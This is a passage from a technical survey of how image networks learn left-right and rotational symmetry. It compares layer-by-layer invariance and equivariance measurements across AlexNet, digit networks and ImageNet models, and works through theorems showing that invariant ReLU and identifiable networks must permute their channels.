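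All the measured barriers concern horizontal flips. Bökman and Kahl note that their argument also works for vertical flips and quarter turns, provided that the training data are symmetric under them. Ordinary photographs are not, since the sky is usually at the top, so a fair test would require networks whose training images include such flips or turns. For quarter turns, the permutations would also have to restore the original order after four applications instead of two. A 45-degree turn does not map a 3×3 filter onto the same grid, so testing it would require interpolation. The GCNN barrier thus applies most directly to pairs like the left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and much less to families like the ten curve detectors, whose members differ by smaller and uneven angles.

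## How does the structure change with depth?

The GCNN barrier is a single number for a whole network, so it can't show which layers contain the mirrored structure. Other studies score each layer separately, and their trends seem contradictory. Symmetry grows with depth in some and shrinks in others, while in AlexNet it dips at the second layer and then partly or fully recovers.

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for separate copies of a feature, the step that combines them, and the invariance that results. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 has all three. Several layers contain mirrored copies, and a later layer combines them into a channel that is invariant on its own. With depth along such a circuit, a score for separate copies should fall while a score for invariance rises, so one network can show both trends.

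### Invariant channels in AlexNet

Lenc and Vedaldi had fitted a linear map to each layer of AlexNet that undoes a transformation of the image. Each row of the map holds the weights that predict one channel from all the channels. If a channel keeps its meaning under the transformation, its row should put most of the weight on the channel itself. Lenc and Vedaldi turned this into a count:

1. Score each channel by dividing the size of its row (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) by the size of the same row without the channel's weight on itself.
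2. Take the $p$ channels with the highest scores and change the map so that it predicts each of them from itself alone, up to a scale factor.
3. Classify images with the changed map, and accept it if performance is at most 5 percent worse than with the original map.
4. Report the largest $p$ that passes.

For example, a channel with a weight of 0.9 on itself and weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on two others scores about 3. If the 0.9 is on a mirrored partner and the channel's own weight is 0.1, the score is about 1.

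| Layer | Channels | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip | Shrinking to 71% of the width | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 96 | 54.2% | 55.2% | 99.0% | 43.8% |
| Conv2 | 256 | 51.2% | 17.6% | 27.0% | 10.5% |
| Conv3 | 384 | 62.0% | 34.4% | 76.8% | 31.3% |
| Conv4 | 384 | 89.3% | 32.3% | 98.4% | 26.3% |
| Conv5 | 256 | 99.6% | 18.4% | 98.4% | 21.9% |

The share of channels invariant to left-right flips rises steeply after the third layer, and at Conv5 all but one of the 256 channels are invariant. For quarter turns and upside-down flips, the share is lower in every later layer than at Conv1. Photographs show animals and cars facing both ways but seldom show them upside down, so training did little to make AlexNet invariant to quarter turns and upside-down flips.

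Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018), in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the same results as showing the most invariance in the middle layers. That is roughly true of the raw counts, because Conv3 and Conv4 have the most channels, but not of the share within each layer. In their own work, they tested only the outputs of AlexNet and a ResNet. Both networks' confidence fell quickly as the photograph was rotated, except for objects that look the same at any angle, such as an orange.

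Lenc and Vedaldi attribute the dip at Conv2 to the spatial pooling between the layers, which does not necessarily preserve the invariance of its input channels. The counts also fit another explanation, that Conv2 may build oriented features from unoriented inputs, as the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 do.

Conv5 could still contain mirrored pairs even though 99.6 percent of its channels count as invariant. The test checks only whether the classifier still works when a channel stays in place. If the next layer adds a left-facing and a right-facing channel with equal weights, its result is the same whether or not the map swaps them back after a flip. Both channels then count as invariant, although each responds to only one direction. So the count at Conv5 may partly reflect how later layers combine mirrored channels, which would reconcile it with the mirrored families that Olah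 and colleagues found in the later layers of InceptionV1.

The test for quarter turns is more lenient in deep layers because it compares the changed map with a fitted map that already performs worse there. The low shares at Conv4 and Conv5 are therefore fairly convincing.

### Rotated digits

Bruintjes and colleagues asked whether a task that involves rotation makes the hidden layers more equivariant to it. They trained a small network, with seven convolutional layers of 20 channels each, on three versions of the MNIST digits:

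- upright digits;
- digits turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees, where the network has to name the digit;
- digits turned in the same way, where the network has to name both the digit and its rotation.

The experiments leave out the digits 0, 1, 6 and 8. A digit such as 8 looks much the same after a half turn, so it would have brought some rotational symmetry into the upright version too. The remaining six digits, in four orientations each, give 24 classes in the third task. The second task requires an output that is invariant to rotation, while the third requires rotation to permute the outputs, since a quarter turn has to move the highest score from "2, upright" to "2, turned by 90 degrees".

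The best-match score measured equivariance at each layer, and the similarity of each channel to itself measured invariance. Both measures were averaged over turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, 2,000 images and three training runs. In all three tasks, equivariance fell with depth up to global pooling, the step near the end that averages each channel over all positions. The curves for the three tasks were nearly the same until the late layers. After global pooling, the score rose again for the two tasks with rotated digits.

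In the early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance. Bruintjes and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly learn rotated versions of a feature in different channels rather than symmetric features in single channels.

The fall in scores with depth is probably real. The grids shrink with depth while the number of channels stays at 20, and chance matches are more likely on small grids, so chance alone should have raised the scores in later layers.

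I would put less weight on the agreement between the tasks.

All the channels respond somewhere along the pen strokes, so any two of them look somewhat alike whatever their filters detect. Part of the early score may come from the shape of the digits, which is the same in all three tasks. Scores for the untrained network would show how much.

Some of the rise after global pooling may come from a change in what the score compares. Each channel is then a single number, with no pattern of positions to correlate, so the score has to compare something else, such as values across images. But it is plausible that the network removes orientation only at the end, as Cohen and Welling's most accurate GCNN for rotated digits did.

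### Convolutional networks and transformers on ImageNet

Bruintjes and colleagues applied the same scores to six published ImageNet networks. Four are convolutional: EfficientNet-B6, EfficientNet-B7, Inception-V3 and ResNeXt-101, a ResNet variant. The other two are a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which alternates between mixing information across image patches and across channels. The researchers divided the layers before global pooling into early, middle and late thirds.

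For rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, the convolutional networks were more equivariant than the other two before global pooling. In *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Motyka (2022) found that the gap between equivariance and invariance was widest in the early layers, especially in ResNeXt-101 and Inception-V3, and almost disappeared in the late ones. If the gap reflects separate rotated copies, most of those copies are in the early layers, as in InceptionV1.

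The order of the networks by rotation equivariance nearly reversed between the hidden layers and the output. The vision transformer and the EfficientNets went from lowest to highest, while ResNeXt-101 and Inception-V3 went from highest to lowest. Rotated copies of filters in early layers therefore don't guarantee an invariant output. The later layers must also weight the copies equally, and a network that classifies mostly upright photographs gains little from doing so.

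For shifts, by contrast, equivariance and invariance were identical in all six networks, so a shift doesn't move a feature from one channel to another. The transformer and MLP-Mixer again scored lower in the early and middle layers, as expected of networks without convolutional weight sharing.

Some of the variation in the shift scores comes from rounding shifts to fit a layer's coarser grid. If a layer is half as wide as the image, a shift of five pixels corresponds to 2.5 positions in that layer. Motyka rounds this down to 2, and in a ResNet-44 the scores in the middle and late layers rose and fell periodically as the shift increased.

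### Equivariance and accuracy

Bruintjes and colleagues also computed the correlation between the six networks' rankings by equivariance and by ImageNet accuracy. For shifts, they found some correlation in the early and middle layers and an almost perfect one at the output. For rotations, they found little correlation before global pooling. In Motyka's version, the correlations for shifts ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 before global pooling. Those for rotations stayed around 0.1 before pooling but became very high after it.

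With only six networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and none of Motyka's hidden-layer correlations does. The networks are also not independent, since EfficientNet-B6 and B7 are two sizes of one design. The results are weak evidence that shift equivariance in hidden layers is associated with accuracy, and no evidence that rotated copies are. They can't show that either one causes higher accuracy.

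### A plain network beside an equivariant one

*Structure is in the zoom* (Amin, 2026) compares a plain network with an equivariant one on digits rotated by random multiples of 90 degrees. Both use the same design of three convolutional layers. The equivariant network applies its layers to all four rotations of the input and keeps the four results side by side. Averaging them gives exactly invariant features.

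Amin measures how many dimensions a layer's activity fills. If the activity has variances $\lambda_i$ along independent directions, the participation ratio is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The ratio is 4 for four equal variances and 1 for a single non-zero variance. Amin adds the images to the sample one rotation at a time and measures how fast the ratio grows, then does the same for random subsets of equal size. The difference between the two growth rates, computed on logarithms, should be about zero if rotation does not affect the layer.

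| Features | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.015 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Equivariant network, rotations kept apart | 0.014 | 0.093 | 0.096 |
| Equivariant network, rotations averaged | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

The values are averages over five training runs. In layer 3, the values in the first two rows varied by 0.05 to 0.06 between runs, so neither the drop in the plain network nor its difference from the equivariant network is strong evidence of a real effect.

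A second, clearer measure is the share of the variance that comes from average differences between the four rotations. In the plain network, this share grew from 0.6 percent in the first layer to 8.8 percent in the third. In the averaged features, it was 0.05 percent at every depth. So the plain network's third layer still held information about the rotation, although the task was only to name the digit. This fits the late rise in the digit experiment of Bruintjes and colleagues.

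Neither of Amin's measures detects rotated copies. A channel that responds only to an upright 7 adds to the differences between rotations even if no other channel responds to a 7 on its side. The pen strokes also contribute, since the raw pixels show the same kind of dependence on rotation.

### Small rotations, shifts and deformations

Lin and colleagues used much gentler changes: rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5 percent of the image, and rescaling by up to 10 percent. Their SEIS scores for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR10 with 100 classes, showed equivariance falling with depth from about 0.95, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. In networks trained on ImageNet, the results depended on the architecture:

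| Network | Equivariance with depth | Invariance with depth |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Falls from 0.94 to 0.51 | Low in the middle, 0.14 at the end |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Stays fairly high | Rises late, to 0.28 |
| Vision transformer | 0.44, then about 0.59, then 0.47 | Between 0.03 and 0.06 |
| MLP-Mixer | Rises from 0.36 to about 0.60 | Rises from 0.03 to 0.12, then about 0.09 |

Part of the trend in convolutional networks follows from the shrinking grid. At the standard image width of 224 pixels, a 5 percent shift is about 11 pixels. The last layers of a ResNet-101 have 7×7 positions, each covering 32 pixels, so the same shift moves a response by about a third of a position. The response mostly stays where it was, which raises the invariance score. The equivariance score falls because the coarse grid cannot represent a third of a step exactly. The transformer and MLP-Mixer keep the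 same number of patches throughout, and neither shows the steady fall in equivariance.

Equivariance can also recover with depth. Lin and colleagues tested networks that label every pixel of an image. The second half of these networks, the decoder, turns coarse features back into a full-size map. In U-Net, whose decoder also receives fine-grained features directly from earlier layers, equivariance first fell in the decoder and then rose markedly.

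Tomasini and colleagues found that tolerance of smooth deformations also grew with depth in their VGG networks, but their shuffling test suggests that smooth filters produce part of this trend without any copies.

### Comparing the studies

| Network | Transformation | Measure | Trend with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Left-right flip | Share of channels that can stay in place | Rises to 99.6% after a small dip |
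| AlexNet | Quarter turn | Share of channels that can stay in place | Falls from 44% to 11%, then stays between 22% and 31% |
| Seven-layer digit network | Turns by multiples of 90° | Best channel match | Falls until global pooling |
| Convolutional ImageNet networks | Turns by multiples of 90° | Best match compared with own match | Gap widest early, almost closed late |
| Plain three-layer digit network | Turns by multiples of 90° | Variance due to rotation | Rises from 0.6% to 8.8% |
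| ResNets | Small rotations, shifts and rescaling | SEIS | Equivariance falls, invariance is highest at or near the end |
| VGG networks | Small smooth deformations | Sensitivity relative to noise | Falls from layer to layer |

The two AlexNet rows use the same network and measure, so only the transformation can explain their difference. Invariance mostly grows with depth for left-right flips and small deformations, which resemble variation that photographs already contain, but it stays low for large rotations, which don't.

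Other differences come from how "invariance" is defined. In the AlexNet measurement, a channel counts as invariant even if its response moves with the image, as long as the response stays in that channel. SEIS also requires the positions to stay the same. So the figures of 99.6 percent at AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 0.14 at the end of ResNet-101 do not contradict each other.

The two equivariance scores also fall for different reasons. Bruintjes and colleagues look for a match in any channel, so their score falls when channels no longer have a good one. Schlesinger and colleagues showed that SEIS can count an exchange between channels as lost information, so a drop in SEIS could reflect either an exchange or a real loss, although small transformations make an exchange less likely.

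A GCNN keeps exact copies in every layer, so depth alone does not make copies disappear. In an ordinary network, errors may accumulate because each imperfect pair makes good pairs harder to form in the next layer. Later features may also have fewer copies, because detecting a dog's head at ten angles is less useful for classifying upright photographs than detecting a curve at ten angles.

For left-right flips, the available scores don't show whether late layers still hold separate copies or have merged them. Bökman and Kahl's mirror test could help because its matching step produces a one-to-one correlation for every layer. Comparing these correlations with each channel's correlation with its own mirrored response, and with the values for an untrained network, would distinguish paired channels from symmetric ones at each depth.

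## Must an invariant network permute its channels?

The invariance loss compared only final outputs, but in networks trained with it, flipping the input permuted the channels of the hidden layers almost exactly, as their low GCNN barriers indicate. Several theorems address whether an invariant network must have this structure. For some activation functions, almost no other structure is possible. For deep ReLU networks the question is still partly open, and some small networks are invariant without any permutation.

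Most of the proofs concern fully connected layers, where each unit outputs a single number instead of a grid. A unit corresponds to a channel, and a layer's weights form a matrix.

### What can pass through ReLU

Suppose that a flip changes the values entering ReLU by an invertible matrix $A$ and the values leaving it by an invertible matrix $B$. Then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Az)=B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\quad\text{for every }z.$$

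*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that this requires $A$ and $B$ to be equal and to have the form $PD$, where $P$ is a permutation and $D$ multiplies each channel by a positive number.

With two channels, the proof takes four steps, which follow the general proof by Bökman and Kahl. Write $A=\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}$.

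1. Set $z=(-1,0)$. ReLU turns this into zeros, so the right side is zero. The left side is $(\mathrm{ReLU}(-a),\mathrm{ReLU}(-c))$, so neither $a$ nor $c$ is negative. In the same way, $z=(0,-1)$ shows that neither $b$ nor $d$ is negative.
2. Set $z=(1,0)$. The left side is the first column of $A$ and the right side is the first column of $B$. Doing the same with $(0,1)$ gives $A=B$.
3. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both positive, and set $z=(b,-a)$. The first entry of $Az$ is $ab-ba=0$. On the right, ReLU turns $z$ into $(b,0)$, so the first entry is $ab$, which is positive. This is a contradiction, so the first row has at most one positive entry. The same argument works for the second row.
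4. Since $A$ is invertible, each row has exactly one non-zero entry, and the two entries are in different columns.

A flip can therefore swap the two channels or leave them in place, with some rescaling, but it cannot mix them. This is why the image classifiers of Bökman, Nordström and Kahl, which store sums and differences of mirrored features, have to convert these back into the mirrored pairs before applying the activation function.

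The rescaling matters little for flips. If a flip turns the channel values $(u,v)$ into $(sv,tu)$, a second flip gives $(stu,stv)$. This must equal $(u,v)$, so $t=1/s$. The two channels are then the same feature at different strengths. Rescaling one of them and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate leaves a plain swap.

For continuous rotations, the lemma rules out reordering the channels altogether. A very small turn should change the channels very little, so its permutation has to leave every channel in place. Any larger turn is a series of very small ones, so it can't reorder the channels either. Gradual rescaling is also impossible, because a full turn restores the image. Therefore, no finite set of ReLU channels can pass a feature from one channel to the next exactly at every angle. Families like the ten curve detectors can only approximate this.

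Other activation functions allow other maps. The entries for tanh and GELU come from *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, and the rest from Godfrey and colleagues.

| Activation function | Invertible linear maps that pass through it |
|---|---|
| None | All of them |
| Sigmoid, GELU | Permutations |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Permutations with positive rescaling |
| Tanh | Permutations with changes of sign |
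| Power, such as $z^3$ | Permutations with any non-zero rescaling |

(GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them.)

Godfrey and colleagues tested the practical effect in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR10. They multiplied the channels of one layer by a random matrix just before ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers. A random permutation with positive rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation of the channel space did. The later layers can exactly undo the permutation and rescaling, but no matrix applied after ReLU can undo a random rotation for every input.

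They also propose that this is why single channels are worth studying. Random mixtures of channels are usually harder for people to interpret than single channels. But mixing the channels after the sum at the end of each block did not make them harder to interpret in a ConvNeXt, or in a ResNet50 altered to have no activation function after that sum.

### The two-layer case

The lemma settles the question for a network with two invertible weight matrices, $f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$. Suppose that the network is equivariant, so that changing the input by a matrix $R_0$ changes the output by a matrix $R_2$:

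$$f(R_0x)=R_2f(x).$$

Write $z=W_1x$. Substituting $x=W_1^{-1}z$ and multiplying both sides by $W_2^{-1}$ gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1R_0W_1^{-1}z\big)=W_2^{-1}R_2W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

This is the equation of the lemma, so both products of matrices equal the same $PD$. Rearranging them gives

$$W_1R_0=PD\,W_1,\qquad R_2W_2=W_2\,PD.$$

The first equation means that transforming the input permutes and rescales the hidden units. The second means that the last layer converts this permutation into the correct change of the output. Each layer is equivariant, and the network as a whole could not be equivariant otherwise. Bökman and Kahl proved this result and showed that it also holds when the layers have biases.

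A network with a single invariant output needs a separate proof, because its $W_2$ is a single row and has no inverse. We can rescale the hidden units so that every weight in $W_2$ is 1 or −1. If $W_1$ is invertible, the transformation must then permute the units with weight 1 among themselves and the units with weight −1 among themselves. This is the condition from the five-pixel example, where a later layer had to give both members of a swapped pair the same weight.

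Few real layers are invertible. At each position, the first layer of VGG11 takes 27 numbers, a 3×3 patch in three colours, and outputs 64, so its weight matrix is not square and cannot be inverted. Bökman and Kahl could drop the assumption of invertibility only for the smallest case, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Any such network that is invariant to swapping its inputs has an equivalent network of the same size in which both layers are equivariant.

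If we treat all hidden states that lead to the same output as one state, a network's symmetry always acts on these merged states. In this abstract sense, the network cannot lose the symmetry in the middle and recover it at the end, as intuition suggests. But the merged states need not form a vector space, so weight matrices may no longer be able to describe the layers.

### When one detector is enough

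If the weights aren't invertible, a single unused unit can break the symmetry. Bökman and Kahl give a network with two inputs and one hidden unit, which outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and has an outgoing weight of 0. The network always outputs 0, so swapping the inputs doesn't change its output. But the swap changes the hidden unit from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and no rescaling turns one into the other. Setting the unit's incoming weights to 0 as well restores the symmetry without changing the network's function.

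The data can also make copies unnecessary. If the filter (−1, +1) from the earlier example of brightness steps is followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions, the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) gives a total of 1, and so does its mirror image (0, 1, 1, 0, 0). A bright bar on a dark background has one rising edge and one falling edge, and mirroring turns each into the other. On any row that starts and ends at the same brightness, the rises add up to as much as the falls, so one channel is invariant on such rows without a mirrored partner. It is not invariant on the earlier row (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), which starts dark and ends bright.

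Bökman and Kahl describe the same situation for photographs. If every picture in a class contains a shape in both orientations, a network needs to detect only one of them. Image classifiers often rely on texture, and a single photograph of an elephant shows its skin texture at many angles. A network with few channels may then gain more from detecting a second texture than from detecting the same texture at another angle. They suggest this might make networks with unconstrained late layers hard to outperform. That would fit their most accurate VGG11s, which had tied weights only in the first two layers.

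A shortage of units can have a similar effect. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has to approximate $|x|$, which stays the same when $x$ changes sign. If both layers are equivariant, the unit's output must also stay the same, so its weight must be 0 and the network outputs 0 everywhere. The asymmetric $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is correct for every positive $x$, so it has half the average error of the zero network when both signs are equally common. With two units, the network can be both equivariant and exact, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$ and the units swap when $x$ changes sign.

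The edge detector and the lopsided unit do not contradict the two-layer result, because neither is invariant for every possible input. But an invariance loss only measures invariance on training images, so a trained network could have a low loss even if its detectors have no partners.

### If the function determines the weights

In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Shahverdi, Marchetti, Bökman and Kohn presented a much more general theorem. In plain words, if a network's function determines its weights up to relabelling, and the network as a whole is equivariant, then every layer is equivariant too. This holds for any number of layers of any width.

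For the formal version, write layer $i$ of $L$ as $f_i(x;\theta_i)$, where $\theta_i$ stands for its weights and biases, and $f(x;\theta)$ for the whole network. Let $K_i$ be the set of relabellings allowed after layer $i$, including any rescaling or changes of sign that the activation function permits. The weights $\theta$ are identifiable if, for any other weights $\theta'$ that give the same function, exactly one series of relabellings $k_i$ connects the two:

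$$f_i(x;\theta'_i)=k_i\,f_i\big(k_{i-1}^{-1}x;\theta_i\big)\quad\text{for every layer } i \text{ and every } x.$$

The input and output keep their order, so $k_0$ and $k_L$ do nothing. Now let a group $G$ act on the inputs and outputs by matrices, and suppose that $f(gx;\theta)=g\,f(x;\theta)$ for every $g$ in $G$ and every $x$. If $\theta$ is identifiable, each $g$ has a relabelling $\rho_i(g)$ in every hidden layer such that

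$$f_i\big(\rho_{i-1}(g)\,x;\theta_i\big)=\rho_i(g)\,f_i(x;\theta_i),$$

where $\rho_0$ and $\rho_L$ stand for the given actions on the input and output. These relabellings also combine in the same way as the transformations, so that $\rho_i(gh)=\rho_i(g)\rho_i(h)$.

The proof compares the network with a disguised version of itself. It is easiest to follow for fully connected layers with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, no biases, and an activation function that allows only permutations:

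1. Replace $W_1$ by $W_1g$ and $W_L$ by $g^{-1}W_L$. The new network transforms the input, runs the old network, and undoes the transformation at the output. Since the old network is equivariant, the new one computes the same function.
2. By identifiability, relabellings must connect the two sets of weights. For the first layer this gives $k_1W_1=W_1g$. The weights of the middle layers have not changed, so there $k_iW_ik_{i-1}^{-1}=W_i$, or $k_iW_i=W_ik_{i-1}$.
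3. These equations say that each layer converts the relabelling of its inputs into a relabelling of its outputs, which is equivariance.
4. Applying $g$ and then $h$ must give the same relabelling as applying the combined transformation, because only one relabelling fits.

For example, $f(x)=\sigma(2x_1+x_2)+\sigma(x_1+2x_2)$ does not change when $x_1$ and $x_2$ swap. Swapping the columns of its first weight matrix turns the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) into (1, 2) and (2, 1), so the relabelling $k_1$ exchanges the two hidden units. Both output weights are 1, so this exchange does not change the output layer.

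The last step of the proof also guarantees that the permutation for a flip is its own inverse, which Bökman and Kahl had only assumed in 2023. The four-step cycle through nearly identical detectors cannot occur, because it would require exact duplicates, which would violate uniqueness.

In a convolutional network, a flip also moves the positions inside every hidden layer, so the proof first mirrors the filters of all layers. If the output is invariant to flips and the final layers discard position, the mirrored network computes the same function as the original. Identifiability then requires permutations that turn each mirrored kernel back into the original, which is the kernel constraint $\tau(\psi)=P_1\psi P_0$. The argument requires that mirroring both a layer's input and its filters exactly mirrors its output. A stride of 2 on a grid of even width breaks this condition. The condition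 can also fail in some networks for sets and graphs, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Inactive and duplicated units

Many weights are not identifiable, because a network may contain units it doesn't need. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* gives the example

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network computes $-2\sigma(x_1+x_2)$, which does not change when we swap the inputs. Yet the first layer isn't equivariant, because the second unit has different input weights, 2 and 3. Its outgoing weight is 0, so the 2 and 3 don't affect the output. Replacing them with zeros gives an equivalent network in which both layers are equivariant.

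The theorem therefore uses a weaker condition. The weights can come from a smaller network with identifiable weights, as long as each extra unit either has all its incoming and outgoing weights set to zero or is a copy that fits the smaller network's symmetry. The paper conjectures that, for a broad class of activation functions, every network has an equivalent of the same size that meets this condition.

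Duplicated units show why the rewriting can matter. Suppose a layer has two identical left-facing detectors, $L_1$ and $L_2$, and one right-facing detector, $R$, and that the next layer computes $0.5L_1+0.5L_2+R$. If the three units output (4, 4, 1) for an image and (1, 1, 4) for its mirror image, the total is 5 in both cases. The network is invariant to the flip, but no permutation of the units turns (4, 4, 1) into (1, 1, 4). The weights are not identifiable either, because weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the two left-facing detectors would give the same total as 0.5 and 0.5.

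Giving $L_1$ the full weight and setting $L_2$ to zero changes the outputs to (4, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 4), which restores the pattern. So the theorem can guarantee that a network has a layerwise equivariant version even when the trained network itself is not layerwise equivariant. A method that matches channels one to one would leave a channel unmatched in this network, although the network is exactly invariant.

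### How much a ReLU network's function reveals

Mathematicians have proved the required identifiability for tanh, a family of sigmoid-like functions, and power functions with sufficiently high exponents. The theorem applies to fully connected networks with these activation functions once we remove unused units. Identifiability is harder to prove for deep ReLU networks.

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. Each first-layer unit creates a straight crease where its input crosses zero. A unit in a later layer creates a crease that bends wherever it meets an earlier one. With enough visible crossings, one can use the creases to work out which layer each unit belongs to and then recover the weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses this idea to show that every fully connected design whose input and hidden layers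 have at least two units has an open set of identifiable weights. Because the set is open, weights in it remain identifiable after any sufficiently small change.

Earlier results were more limited. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, found conditions under which a finite sample of outputs determines a deep network's weights locally (among nearby weights). They found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient only for shallow networks.

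Grillo and Montúfar also found the opposite behaviour. Many designs with at least two hidden layers, and at least four units in the last of them, have another open set of weights that are not identifiable, even though no network with fewer units in those layers computes the same function. The cause is a pair of units that are always active. If a unit's input is positive for every image, ReLU never changes it and it creates no crease. Two such units form a purely linear block, and any invertible 2×2 matrix $M$ can mix them:

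$$VW=(VM^{-1})(MW),$$

where $W$ holds their incoming weights and $V$ their outgoing ones. Removing unused units does not help here, because both units are needed.

A symmetry can act on such a pair without permuting it. An example is a network with two pixels that are never negative and the units $p=3x_1+x_2$ and $q=x_1+x_2$. The next layer can recover the pixels as $x_1=(p-q)/2$ and $x_2=(3q-p)/2$, so the network can reproduce its input, which makes it equivariant to swapping the pixels. But the swap turns $p$ into $x_1+3x_2=4q-p$, which mixes the two units. This doesn't contradict the ReLU lemma, which requires its equation to hold for negative inputs too. In an equivalent network with the units $x_1$ and $x_2$, the swap would exchange the units.

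ReLU layers can achieve the same freedom when their inputs have both signs, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z.$$

A unit and its negated copy together preserve $z$, because the next layer can recover it by subtracting one output from the other. With four units for $p$, $-p$, $q$ and $-q$, the example works for any values of $x_1$ and $x_2$. After a swap, the first unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(4q-p)$, which has a crease where $4q=p$. None of the original four units has a crease there, so no linear combination of their outputs can produce this function. The hidden layer is therefore not even linearly equivariant, although the network as a whole is.

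For this reason, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* says that a theorem for ReLU may need a larger set of relabellings than permutations with positive rescaling. It credits Agrawal and Ostrowski (2022) with solving this problem for invariant networks with one hidden layer by rewriting the network in a form that removes the ambiguity.

We don't know how much of the space of ReLU weights is identifiable, and Grillo and Montúfar list this as an open question. Even a full answer might not cover symmetric networks, because exactly flip-invariant weights make up a very small part of the space, and the identifiable set could be large and still miss many of them. Convolutional networks also occupy a very small part of the space of fully connected weights, because they repeat the same filter at every position.

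The theorem also doesn't cover networks with skip connections, which add the input of a block to its output. If all the weights of a block in a ResNet are zero, the block passes its input on unchanged and the network is effectively shallower, so the function determines less about the weights. Godfrey and colleagues found that relabelling at the end of a block still has a simple effect if all the layers joined by skip connections share it, but they could not find a similar rule for layers inside a block. The low GCNN barrier of the ResNet50 trained with an invariance loss suggests that matched channels can still appear in networks with skip connections, though there is no proof that they must.

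Even where the theorem applies, it assumes exact equivariance and gives no estimate for a network that is only nearly equivariant. It also doesn't determine which permutation occurs, since a layer whose channels are all symmetric and a layer made of mirrored pairs both satisfy it. The section "What in training produces the structure?" covers how training reaches either arrangement.

### Tanh, GELU and attention on CIFAR10

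The 2026 paper illustrates the theorem with the small CIFAR10 networks mentioned earlier, trained on images cropped and reduced to 14×14 pixels. Each network has four fully connected layers, with 64 units in the first. Some are autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, and others are classifiers. The first activation function is either tanh or GELU, and the later ones are GELU. All the networks were trained with mirrored images throughout, but the penalty for breaking the left-right symmetry applied only in the second half of training.

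With tanh, most first-layer filters were symmetric or had a copy that was either mirrored or both mirrored and negated. Mirroring the image therefore permutes the units and flips some of their signs, which are the two changes that tanh allows. With GELU, many filters instead had a negated copy that was not mirrored, especially in the autoencoder. GELU satisfies $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$, which is useful in an autoencoder because its task is to pass the image through unchanged.

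To measure the difference, the researchers fitted a linear map for mirroring on 100,000 samples of random noise and tested it on another 100,000. The table shows the median size of the prediction error relative to the size of the layer's output.

| Output measured after | Direction of mirroring | Autoencoder, tanh | Autoencoder, GELU | Classifier, tanh | Classifier, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
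| First activation function | Left-right | 0.029 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.19 |
| First activation function | Up-down | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Second set of weights | Left-right | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| Second set of weights | Up-down | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

In the autoencoders, the first-layer error for left-right mirroring was 0.029 with tanh and 0.40 with GELU. After the next set of weights, the GELU error fell to 0.11. The identity predicts this drop, because the next layer has to subtract the two copies before the bypassed values reappear. The GELU classifier's smaller first-layer error, 0.19, also fits, because a classifier doesn't have to preserve as much of the image.

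The evidence for a permutation in the tanh networks comes from their filters, because the low tanh errors, like those of other linear fits, do not by themselves show one. The researchers sorted the filters into kinds for display but gave no numerical score for how well the copies match. They also tuned the networks by hand for illustration, using unusually strong weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) to make the filters more distinct. The contrast between tanh and GELU is large enough to be convincing, but ordinary networks may have less tidy filters.

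The theorem also extends to attention layers, which combine information from different parts of an image using weights that depend on the image. Such a layer runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head counts as a unit, so permuting the heads is an allowed relabelling. In an autoencoder with eight heads, mirroring the image approximately mirrored the attention pattern in most heads. The first and fifth heads also swapped patterns, much as the left-facing and right-facing dog channels do. This is a single example judged by eye, and identifiability is still unproved for deep networks with the usual form of attention.

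## What in training produces the structure?

The theorem on identifiable weights describes the structure an invariant network must have, but not how training produces it. Four causes are plausible. Photographs may contain the same patterns in many orientations. Augmentation, which adds transformed versions of the training images, may lead a network to treat those versions alike. A network with few channels may have to represent features compactly. Gradient descent may favour symmetric weights when the data are symmetric. These causes can act together, and few experiments separate their effects.

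### Regularities of the images

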